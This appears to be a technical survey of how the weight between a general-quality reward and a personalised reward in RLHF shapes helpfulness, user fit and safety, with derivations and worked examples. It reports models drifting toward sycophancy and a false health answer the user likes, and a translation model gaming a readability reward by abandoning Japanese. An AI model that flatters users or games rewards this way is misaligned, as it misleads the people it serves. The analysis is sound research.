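# Combining a general-quality reward with a personalised reward: what the mixing weight does to helpfulness, user fit and safety

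## The two rewards and why they are combined

A language model that adapts to its users can learn from two scores. One rates how good an answer is for people in general, and the other rates how well it suits a particular user. Developers combine the scores in a weighted sum. Giving the personal score more weight should fit the model more closely to each user, but may make it less accurate or less safe. The approach extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

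### Learning a reward from people's choices

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Last, they train the first model, now called the policy, to write answers that score highly.

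The method relies on choices because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, gives a real example. Someone asked several chatbots who the South African president was. One replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political posts change. The person chose the second answer.

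To turn many such choices into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, the probability that a person picks y₁ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

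The policy, written π, assigns a probability to every possible answer. Its training maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, normally the instruction-following model from the first step. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref, as the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the answers that the policy writes. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from π_ref to gain reward. This trade-off between reward and divergence has an exact solution.

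The penalty is there because the reward model only estimates what people like, and a policy that drifts too far can score well by exploiting its errors. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts, gives two reasons for including it. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. People preferred the summaries of a small model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated human examples.

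A single reward made sense for that task because the researchers had decided what a good summary was and trained their labellers to judge by the same standard. The labellers ended up agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). There is no such agreed standard for judging a general chatbot's responses.

### Where one shared reward fails

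Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's choices and ignores who made them. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out that this assumes every user has the same probability of picking the first of two given answers. They think the assumption is reasonable for qualities such as factuality and safety, but poor for style. They then prove that a reward fitted under it reproduces the majority's vote, since the probability it gives to one answer beating another is the share of people who chose that answer.

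Suppose 100 users compare a long answer with a short one, and 70 always prefer the long answer while 30 always prefer the short one. A reward model fitted to their choices gives the long answer a 0.70 probability of being preferred, which means its score is higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Training on that reward pushes the policy towards long answers for all 100 users, including the 30 who always prefer short ones.

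Li and colleagues also prove that the error falls unevenly. The shared figure of 0.70 is off by 0.3 for each of the 70 people who always pick the long answer, and by 0.7 for each of the 30 who never do. If the split were 90 to 10, the errors would be 0.1 and 0.9, so members of a smaller minority face a larger error. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an even split, in which one user wants a formal answer and another wants a casual one. The two answers end up with nearly equal scores, so the reward helps neither user.

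How much it matters to combine the two rewards depends on how much people's preferences differ. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, offering them everyday prompts with answers that leaned towards different values, such as religious or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of the 21 language models in the study clustered around secular and individualist values, which matched only 41% of the people's preferences. However, the researchers had picked the survey answers to differ on these values, and the typical participant was near the middle, so people's preferences probably differ less in ordinary chat.

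People also agree on many of the qualities they want in a language model. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to rate the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Reflecting the user's own values averaged 54, with ratings scattered across the scale. Roughly, a general reward covers the qualities most people want, and a personal reward covers those on which they differ.

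### Two scores and a weight

The general reward, r_g, scores an answer's quality the same way for every user. It can come from a reward model fitted to pooled human choices, as above, or from a judge model, which is a language model that grades answers, sometimes against a written checklist. For mathematics or programming, developers can use an automatic check of whether the result is correct. A reward model fitted to pooled choices reflects the majority's taste. A correctness check avoids this problem but covers only questions with checkable answers.

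The personal reward, r_u, scores how well an answer suits user u. Its most direct source is u's own choices between answers. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) catalogues others, including preferences the user has stated outright, profile details such as age or occupation, past conversations and writing, and behaviour such as clicks. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the PRISM participants returned two years later and rated the acceptability of methods based on explicit judgements and stated preferences at an average of 74 out of 100, against 52 for methods that infer preferences without asking.

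The combined reward is a weighted sum:

r(x, y, u) = (1 − λ) · r_g(x, y) + λ · r_u(x, y), with λ between 0 and 1.

The combined reward replaces the single reward in the RLHF objective, and the KL penalty stays the same. The number λ is the personal weight. Combining several rewards in a weighted sum is called linear scalarisation. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) were early to frame personalisation this way in *Personalized Soups*, with one reward for each of several conflicting preferences.

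At λ = 0 the personal reward has no weight, so everyone gets the same policy, as in ordinary RLHF. At λ = 1 the general reward is gone, and only the KL penalty limits how far the policy shifts toward whatever r_u rewards most.

λ is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, a value of 0.5 gives the rewards equal influence only if their scores have similar ranges. Jang and colleagues got better results from one reward model that covered all their preferences than from several separate ones, and they suspected this was because different models' scores are hard to put on a common scale. Second, the two rewards overlap. When a user picks an answer that names the right president over one that names the wrong one, that choice gives r_u some information about accuracy, so setting λ = 1 does not remove general quality entirely.

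Guan and colleagues argue that universal values such as honesty and harmlessness should set limits, and that personal preferences should operate only within them. A weighted sum doesn't enforce such limits, because with any λ above zero, a large enough gain in r_u can outweigh a loss in r_g.

### Why the personal reward is risky alone

The first difficulty is that each user provides little data. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons for one narrow task. Zhang and colleagues count 19 comparisons for the median PRISM participant, across six conversations on any subject they liked. A reward model for one person has to extrapolate from those few choices to every future prompt. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) consider it impractical to gather enough data for each user, or to store a separate model copy for each, and propose learning from similar users instead.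 A general reward is a cruder way to make up for the missing data, since it gives a usable score on prompts unlike any the user has judged.

The choices may also carry little information. If every answer leans secular, a religious user's choices reveal almost nothing about their religious values. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models towards particular values on PRISM's prompts, using a judge model to choose between answers. The fine-tuned models beat the original model hardly more often than chance when the judge chose between PRISM's own answers, but about 70 to 90% of the time when it chose between answers generated to differ from one another.

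PRISM-X gives some idea of how much individual data adds. The returning participants compared four models without knowing which was which. On the first reply, they chose a model fine-tuned for them individually 31.8% of the time, a model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled choices 28.5%, the untuned model 22.0%, and a model with the user's details in its prompt 17.7%. After full conversations, the individually tuned model scored about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning what people in general like. The individually tuned model's training loss also combined the person's own choices with everyone's, so the experiment does not show how a purely personal reward would have done. With 19 comparisons per person, it might well have done worse.

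The other risk, which more data would not remove, is that a user's choices can reward something bad. Li and colleagues built an artificial version of the 70/30 example from Reddit summaries, in which seven workers always chose the longer summary and three always chose the shorter. Their personalised model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the other three. Li and colleagues count this as correct, because a user who always prefers the shorter text gives the highest reward to an empty one. But an empty summary is useless, and a sensible general reward would have penalised it.

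Real users reward subtler faults such as sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. An AI grader scored the PRISM-X conversations for sycophancy, and the two fine-tuned models scored half a point higher on a ten-point scale than the other models. With length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a participant rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. The difference between the models covers pooled and individual tuning together, so replacing one person's approval with everyone's does not solve the problem. A general reward guards against flattery only if it draws on something besides approval, such as a correctness check. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "personalization tax" for the loss of general ability or safety that can come with fitting a model to individuals.

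### The preference datasets

Five datasets supply most of the evidence on these questions, and they differ in whether a person made the choices.

PRISM contains ratings from 1,500 real people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 models in late 2023 and rated the answers. Each rating links to the participant's profile. Zhang and colleagues at Meta collected Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 human annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a median of 67 comparisons per person. The answers were generated to differ from one another.

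Reddit TL;DR is the set of summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. The labellers were real people, but they were trained towards a common standard and so tended to agree. Dong and colleagues found that each of the five busiest labellers made the same choice as the majority 81 to 87% of the time, which leaves little to personalise. Some experiments on this dataset, including the one with the empty summaries, replace the labellers' choices with invented ones, so a method tested on TL;DR has not always been tested on human preferences.

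The other two datasets simulate their users. In Personalized Soups (P-SOUPS), GPT-4 chose between answers under six instructions that form three opposed pairs: simple or expert, concise or thorough, friendly or unfriendly. These opposed instructions build in disagreement, and Dong and colleagues found that on 98% of the comparisons, at least 30% of the simulated users disagreed with the majority. PersonalLLM has 10,402 prompts with eight good answers each. Its users are weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models, so researchers can generate as many as they need. Zollo and colleagues claim only that these users are varied enough to make a hard test, not that they behave like people.

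In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues tested one kind of simulated user by having GPT-4o play each participant from that person's profile. When GPT-4o ranked each participant's four conversations, the overall standing of the models closely matched the one from real people (a correlation of 0.99). But it picked the participant's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, while people's own ratings agreed with their rankings 69% of the time. It also reversed the order of the top two methods, placing pooled tuning ahead of individual tuning. PersonalLLM builds its users differently and may not share these faults, but a narrow win for a personalised method among simulated users is weak evidence that real users would notice the difference.

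## What the weight does to the trained model

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, so a short formula gives the optimal policy at any λ. Three made-up answers are enough to show how it behaves.

### The policy that training aims for

Take one prompt, and let r(y) stand for the combined reward of answer y. Training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

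where the probabilities must add up to 1. Introduce a multiplier μ for that constraint and set the derivative for each answer to zero:

r(y) − β·log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β + μ = 0.

Since β and μ are the same for every answer, log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] must equal r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials and writing out the two rewards gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp([(1 − λ)·r_g(y) + λ·r_u(y)] / β) / Z,

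where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising answers while the model writes them, includes this derivation and credits the formula to Rafailov and colleagues (2023). The solution is unique for any β above zero. Real training only approaches it, because it takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of answers.

Suppose a user who likes a herbal sleep remedy asks whether it works. Answer A is accurate but dry, and this user dislikes dry answers. Answer B is friendlier and leaves out a minor caveat. Answer C falsely tells the user that the remedy is proven. Their scores are:

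- A: r_g = 1.0, r_u = 0
- B: r_g = 0.8, r_u = 0.6
- C: r_g = 0, r_u = 1.0

The combined scores are 1 − λ for A, 0.8 − 0.2λ for B and λ for C. A scores highest while λ is below 0.25, B from there up to about 0.67, and C above that. With β = 0.2 and a reference model that is equally likely to write each answer, the formula gives these probabilities and average rewards:

| λ | A | B | C | average r_g | average r_u |
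|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

At λ = 0.5, answer B scores highest, but the model still gives the false answer, C, about one time in five. λ determines which answer scores highest, while β controls how strongly the model favours it. Lowering β to 0.05 would cut C to about 2%, but it would also let the model move further from the reference model, giving it more room to exploit errors in either reward.

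The harm from a large personal weight also depends heavily on how often the reference model already produces the kind of answer that the user wrongly likes. If the reference model wrote C only 1% of the time and split the rest evenly between A and B, the trained model would write C about 0.5% of the time at λ = 0.5 and only 12% of the time, rather than 88%, at λ = 1.

Let π_g be the ideal policy for the general reward alone and π_u the ideal policy for the personal reward alone. The formula then makes the combined policy proportional to π_g^(1−λ) · π_u^λ, a weighted geometric mean, so an answer that is very unlikely under either policy tends to stay unlikely under the combined one. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) builds on this kind of split by training a separate policy for each reward and leaving the trade-off open until the model is in use.

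### Adding a multiple of the personal reward

Some developers leave the general reward at full strength and add a multiple of the personal one, r_g + w·r_u. This looks like a harmless change of notation, but it also affects the KL penalty. The sum can be rearranged as

r_g + w·r_u = (1 + w) · [(1 − λ)·r_g + λ·r_u], with λ = w/(1 + w).

The policy depends on the reward divided by β, so the extra factor of 1 + w has the same effect as reducing the penalty to β′ = β/(1 + w). Raising w therefore gives the personal reward a larger share and also lets the policy drift further from the reference model.

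With β = 0.2, setting w = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5 and β′ = 0.1. B's probability rises to 0.79, compared with 0.58 in the table. Setting w = 4 corresponds to λ = 0.8 and β′ = 0.04, and the model writes C 98% of the time, compared with 67% if the penalty stayed at 0.2. If an experiment raises w and the model gets worse, some of the damage may come from the weaker penalty. Multiplying β by 1 + w at each setting keeps the effective penalty constant.

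### Why λ means nothing without the scales

Tripling every personal score changes r_u to 0, 1.8 and 3.0 but leaves the user's tastes and their ranking of the answers the same. B now overtakes A at λ = 0.10, and C overtakes B at λ = 0.40. At λ = 0.5, C, the false answer, scores highest, and the model writes it 73% of the time. In general, multiplying r_u by c turns a stated weight of λ into an effective weight of cλ / (1 − λ + cλ). Here c = 3, so a stated weight of 0.5 becomes an effective weight of 0.75.

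Reward models fitted to users' choices can easily differ in scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that the user prefers one to the other, so scores are spaced more widely for a user who chooses consistently than for one who wavers. If developers give both users the same mixing weight λ, the consistent user's taste has more influence on the combined reward.

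The usual remedy is to standardise each reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Zhang, Jiang and Yang (2025) needed this in *MOSLIM* because their reward model could, for example, grade helpfulness on five levels but harmlessness on only two. They keep a running mean and standard deviation for each preference and use them to standardise every score before adding. If we standardise the rewards for the three sleep-remedy answers, the switches come at λ = 0.24 and 0.66, and multiplying r_u doesn't move them.

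One drawback of standardising is that it gives someone with mild preferences the same spread of scores as someone with strong ones, though it might be sensible to adapt less to the person with mild preferences. The result also depends on which answers are used to calculate the mean and standard deviation, and both are rough estimates for a user with few recorded choices.

*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) sets a separate limit, measured in KL divergence, on how far each reward may move the policy. A developer can choose these limits without knowing the range of each reward, whereas choosing weights requires knowing it.

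Scale also affects how fast a model learns. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training raises the reward very slowly when reward variance is low, even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. Reward variance measures how far apart the reward model scores the answers that the policy is likely to write. Multiplying a reward by c multiplies its variance by c². The closed-form policy describes where training would end up if it ran long enough, but in a short run, a general reward that barely separates the policy's answers may have little effect compared with a personal reward that spreads them widely.

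### What group-normalised training does to λ

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a widely used training algorithm, standardises rewards itself. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

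When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and then normalise the total. This has some unwelcome effects, but the division helpfully cancels any common factor. As a result, r_g + w·r_u and the λ form give the same advantages, and raising w no longer loosens the KL penalty.

The reward that varies more within the group dominates the advantage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, for uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If the standard deviation is 1 for r_g and 5 for r_u, then at λ = 0.5 the advantage has a correlation of 0.98 with r_u and only 0.20 with r_g. The two rewards would have equal influence at λ = 1/6.

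Ichihara and colleagues trained models on English–Japanese translation with rewards for accuracy and readability, and the readability scores varied more. One model, Llama-3.2-3B, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. In one example from the paper, this output scored a near-perfect 0.99 for readability. Over the whole test set, a judge model preferred the trained model to the original only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers standardised each reward separately before adding them, the figure was 68.8%.

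A more serious problem for personalisation arises when all the answers in a group tie on the general reward, because the size of λ then has no effect on the advantages. Suppose four answers to a maths problem are all correct, so r_g = 1 for each, and their personal scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The total minus its mean is λ·(r_u − 0.5), and the standard deviation of the total is λ × 0.224. Dividing the first by the second cancels λ, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 whether λ is 0.01 or 0.99. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) states the general rule that multiplying a reward by any positive number leaves its group-standardised advantage unchanged.

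Ties are common when r_g is a pass-or-fail check. On easy questions every answer passes, so the personal reward alone determines what the model learns. That may be fine, since all the answers are correct. But on hard questions every answer fails, and training reinforces whichever wrong answer the user would like best. A small λ does not protect against this, although the KL penalty still does. Near-ties have much the same effect. If r_g has a standard deviation of 0.01 within the group and r_u has one of 0.4, the personal reward still has almost all the influence at λ = 0.1.

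The simplest repair researchers have tried is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, which makes the advantage in a tie proportional to λ again. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task where a small model had to call software tools in a required format. The model's tool calls improved, but it got the format right 0% of the time.

The paper's method standardises each reward within the group, adds the weighted results, and then normalises the sum across the whole batch of prompts. When every response in a group has the same general reward r_g, the general part is zero and the personal part keeps its factor of λ. The final normalisation does not cancel this factor as long as r_g varies on some other prompts in the batch. On the tool task, average accuracy rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with this method, and correct formatting rose from 76.3% to 80.7%.

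*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, argues for standardising the rewards separately by proving that if they are added first, two answers with the same weighted total get the same advantage, however they earned it. At λ = 0.5 the accurate answer A and the false answer C both total 0.5, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. The proof is correct, but separate standardising still produces a weighted sum within any one group, so other pairs of answers will tie instead. The weights become (1 − λ)/σ_g and λ/σ_u, where σ_g and σ_u are the standard deviations of the two rewards in that group. The effective weight therefore changes from prompt to prompt, and a trivial difference in r_g can count as much as a large one.

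*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted total but changes what it is divided by. The variance of a sum includes the covariances between its parts, so GRPO makes smaller updates when the rewards rise and fall together and larger ones when they conflict. A reward with a large range can dominate this adjustment. In the paper's example with three rewards, one supplies 91% of the variance. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale. In a tie the divisor becomes 1, so λ keeps its effect. On four coding benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model solved an average of 51.5% of problems with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. However, the weighted total is unchanged, so a personal reward with a large range still outweighs a general reward with a small one.

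This makes studies harder to compare. Two teams can both report λ = 0.3 but train towards quite different trade-offs, because one normalised the total reward and the other normalised each reward separately.

### Where the rewards agree

The combined reward equals r_g + λ·(r_u − r_g), so λ acts only on the difference between the two rewards. If the user's scores on a prompt match the general scores, as they might when the prompt asks for a date and everyone wants the correct one, λ has no effect on that prompt. The same is true if the two scores differ by the same amount for every response to the prompt.

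Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, make this exact. They plot the outcome of training as a point, with one objective on each axis and the KL penalty included in both, and ask how fast the point moves as the weight changes. For a single prompt, the speed is

(1/β) · √((1 − λ)² + λ²) · Var(r_g − r_u),

where the variance is taken over the answers that the current policy writes. In the sleep-remedy example this variance is 0.14 at λ = 0, 0.43 at λ = 0.5 and 0.17 at λ = 1. The table shows the result. Average r_g falls by 0.08 over the first quarter of the range and by 0.34 over the third.

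Evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced models. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts, using one reward for quality and another for factual faithfulness. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring models was about 5.9 times the smallest. Choosing the weights according to how fast the model changes cut that ratio to about 2.9, though this figure varied a lot between test batches. An experiment that tries only λ = 0, 0.5 and 1 could easily miss the region where accuracy drops.

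Some pairs of rewards conflict more than others. Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, scored one model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness and found rank correlations of −0.51 and −0.61 on two datasets. Changing the weight between those two rewards can therefore greatly change which answers score highest. General and personal rewards probably conflict less, since a user's own choices also reflect accuracy and clarity. If a study varies λ and finds no loss of quality, it may have used prompts on which the user's preferences and the general reward mostly agreed.

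### Compromises that no weight selects

The best-known objection to weighted sums is that they can miss good compromises. If B instead scores 0.4 on both rewards, it totals 0.4 at every λ, while the better of A and C always totals at least 0.5, so no weight makes B the best answer. Yet neither A nor C beats B on both rewards, so B is on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where one reward can rise only if the other falls.

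On a plot of r_g against r_u, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. Maximising the total means pushing that line outwards until it touches the last available point. If the frontier has a dent, the line stops at the points on either side and never reaches the bottom of the dent. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) makes this argument against fixed weights and proposes changing them during training.

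The objection is weaker for a language model, because the model samples its answers. A policy that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 0.5 on both rewards, which beats B's 0.4. Any policy's average rewards are a probability-weighted mix of the scores of individual answers, so the set of achievable averages is convex. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for training with a KL penalty, varying the weight from 0 to 1 reaches the whole frontier if the policy can take any form and explores enough.

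*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* correctly objects that the relation between a model's internal parameters and its average rewards is far from convex, and Jiang and colleagues accept this for their own setting. But the frontier depends on which answer distributions the model can produce, and a large language model can produce a very wide range. The parameters still matter because training may get stuck before it reaches the frontier.

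This may have happened in *ParetoHqD* (2025), which trains on data selected to lie near the frontier. The paper reports that rival methods based on weighted sums covered only a small part of the trade-off between objectives, and it attributes this to the weighted sum. Unevenly spaced weights or incomplete training could have produced the same result.

A weighted sum therefore loses nothing on average, in principle. But without a KL penalty, a user who asks about the sleep remedy once gets either the dry answer or the false one, never the compromise. The average of 0.5 comes from an even chance of getting a good answer that the user dislikes or a bad answer that the user likes. With the changed B, a uniform reference model, β = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, the model writes A 38% of the time, C 38% and B 23%. B appears only because the KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model.

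### Non-linear rewards

Developers can favour compromises between the two rewards by replacing the weighted sum with a function that penalises a poor score on either one. The standard choice is the weighted Tchebycheff function, which measures how far an answer falls short of an ideal score on each reward, multiplies each shortfall by that reward's weight, and keeps only the larger result. The best answer is the one for which this result is smallest.

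With an ideal of 1 for both rewards and λ = 0.5, A falls 1 short on the personal reward, which gives 0.5 after weighting. C gives 0.5 in the same way. The changed B falls 0.6 short on both rewards, which gives 0.3 for each, so B wins. It also wins at any other λ between 0.375 and 0.625.

The result depends on whether the developer applies the function to each answer or to the policy's average rewards. The coin flip between A and C averages 0.5 on each reward, a weighted shortfall of only 0.25, so it beats B again when the function is applied to averages. A developer who wants the user to see compromise answers has to apply the function to each answer. The function's value is then itself a reward, and the closed-form policy holds with it in place of the weighted sum.

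Results in small test problems match the theory reasonably well. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared methods in a simple simulated environment whose frontier had a dent. With 11 weights, the weighted sum did poorly at finding solutions in the dent. The Tchebycheff function found several, though not the whole frontier. A method that tracks the set of undominated outcomes without using weights found all but one solution.

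Neural networks are harder to train with a non-linear function of the objectives than with a weighted sum. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026), a robotics paper, reports that a fixed Tchebycheff function often makes training unstable. Its method uses a smoother version when the objectives conflict and a sharper one when they agree. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several non-linear functions with a standard training algorithm and describes how they failed, in one case because the training signal became too noisy. *Projection Optimization* (2025) avoids this difficulty by breaking a non-linear problem into a series of weighted-sum problems, each easy to solve.

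In some experiments with language models, the non-linear approach worked better than a weighted sum. *C-MORAL* (2026) trains language models to improve several properties of a molecule at once. Weighted sums improved the easy properties but damaged the molecule's basic structure, while non-linear functions kept every property within safe bounds. Rescaling all the scores to between 0 and 1 improved training further, so differences in scale were part of the problem there too.

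*UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to personalisation. It trains a library of small neural networks, each of which turns an answer's scores into a single value. The networks can make different nonlinear trade-offs between rewards, but a higher score on any reward always raises the value. For each training answer, the method finds the network that ranks it highest relative to other answers and labels the prompt with that network's identifying number. The language model learns what kind of answer goes with each number. To personalise the model, the system picks the network that best fits the user's stated priorities or a few answers the user has graded. Using percentile ranks for the labels prevents a network that tends to give high values from being matched with most of the training answers. This safeguard is absent when a user states priorities, because the system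 then picks the network that gives the highest raw value to the outcome the user wants.

Non-linear functions help only if there is a real trade-off. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which uses the Tchebycheff function to improve the software around AI agents, acknowledges this limit. In one of its searches, only two candidates were on the frontier in the early rounds, and by the last round a single candidate was best on both objectives.

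Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA tried a blunter approach, making one reward conditional on the other, after finding that changing the weights had little effect. They trained a model to solve maths problems correctly and to keep its answers under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, so the model learned that first and its accuracy dropped. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed how often answers exceeded the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points on AIME, a set of competition problems, but cutting it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

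They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With their GDPO method, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Smaller changes in the weight now also had a steady effect. The same rule would suit personalisation, with an answer earning its personal reward only if its general reward passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, answer C would earn no personal reward at any λ. Multiplying the two rewards has a similar effect on C. This is closer to the limit that Guan and colleagues want universal values to set, though it depends on the general reward reliably scoring bad answers below the threshold.

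Other methods adjust the training steps instead of the rewards. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known technique that computes the best direction of change for each objective and finds a combined direction that improves them all. Training stops when no such direction exists. The paper's method rescales the directions so that objectives with more room to improve have more influence on the combined direction. A version for individual users gives every direction the same length and then applies the user's weights, which removes the scale problem in the training steps.

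Training for helpfulness alone gave scores of 9.5 for helpfulness and −11.8 for harmlessness. Training for harmlessness alone gave −7.2 for helpfulness and 13.1 for harmlessness, because the model refused most requests. The main method scored 7.5 for helpfulness and 7.9 for harmlessness, against 7.3 and 5.9 for the technique it builds on.

In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that such methods are too cautious. When two objectives conflict, the training steps can cancel out and training stalls, even if accepting a temporary loss on one objective would lead to a better policy. Their method shrinks the penalty for doing worse on one objective whenever the others gain enough. A judge model gave it an average of 7.49 out of 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness combined, against 7.03 for the method of Li and colleagues. They did not compare it with ordinary training on a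 weighted sum, so it isn't clear how much the sum limited the other methods.

This leniency is dangerous for personalisation because the more a user likes a bad answer, the less the formula penalises it. For example, if an answer has a personal advantage of 1 and a general advantage of −0.5, and the method's temperature is set to 1, the formula cuts the general penalty by nearly half, to about −0.27.

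## Mixing two training losses instead of two rewards

A developer can also use the weight to mix two training losses. Li and colleagues developed Personalised RLHF (P-RLHF), an early and widely used method of this kind, in response to the majority-vote problem. Its weight, α, resembles λ, but the general part of the loss never scores the answers written for a known user.

### One model with many embeddings

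P-RLHF trains a single language model for everyone. Each known user gets an embedding, a short block of numbers that the model reads in front of the prompt as if it were a few extra words. In the simplest version, the embedding of user i is

e_i = e₀ + o_i.

All users share e₀, and each user i has their own offset o_i. Training adjusts both, along with the language model itself. For a new user, the model uses only e₀, called the generic embedding. Li and colleagues suggest that e₀ captures what people have in common on matters such as factuality and safety, but the training does not enforce this. e₀ encodes whatever helps predict the recorded choices.

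A second version builds each user's embedding as a weighted mix of K shared components, so users with similar tastes can get similar mixes. In both versions, developers can add a written profile of the user to the prompt. The embeddings are small compared with the language model, so the method needs much less storage than Personalized Soups, which trains a separate model for each preference.

### The P-DPO loss

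Li and colleagues train the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the closed-form expression for the policy to give an answer's reward as β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a constant, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Every policy therefore has an implied reward, and training can fit that reward directly to people's choices.

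Let h_u(y) = β·log[π(y | x, u) / π_ref(y | x)] be the implied reward when the model reads user u's embedding, and let h₀(y) be the same quantity with the generic embedding. For each recorded choice of y₁ over y₂ by user u, the personalised version, P-DPO, has the loss

−α · log σ(h_u(y₁) − h_u(y₂)) − (1 − α) · log σ(h₀(y₁) − h₀(y₂)).

The first term is small when the model, given u's embedding, predicts u's choice. The second term uses the same choice without identifying the user. Over the whole dataset, the second term amounts to ordinary DPO on pooled choices, so it fits the majority. The offsets get no training at α = 0, and the model never trains with the generic embedding by itself at α = 1.

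Suppose a user who likes short summaries picks the shorter of two. The model gives that choice a probability of 0.88 with the user's own embedding and 0.30 with the generic embedding. Before weighting, the two loss terms are −log 0.88 = 0.13 and −log 0.30 = 1.20. Training can reduce the larger term only by changing what the model predicts for an unknown user.

### Why α sets no floor under quality

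A combined reward penalises a bad answer no matter how much user u likes it, but the P-DPO loss has no such penalty. The personalised policy and the user's offset appear only in the first term of the loss. Since α multiplies that whole term, it changes the size of the offset's gradient but not its direction.

If the model could learn each user's behaviour independently, training could minimise the two loss terms separately, and the best personalised policy would be the same at any α above zero. For example, if the choices of the user who asks about the herbal sleep remedy follow the Bradley–Terry model with the personal scores given earlier, P-DPO's ideal policy for them is the one in the λ = 1 row of the table. Under that policy, the model writes the false answer 88% of the time, whether α is 0.01 or 0.99.

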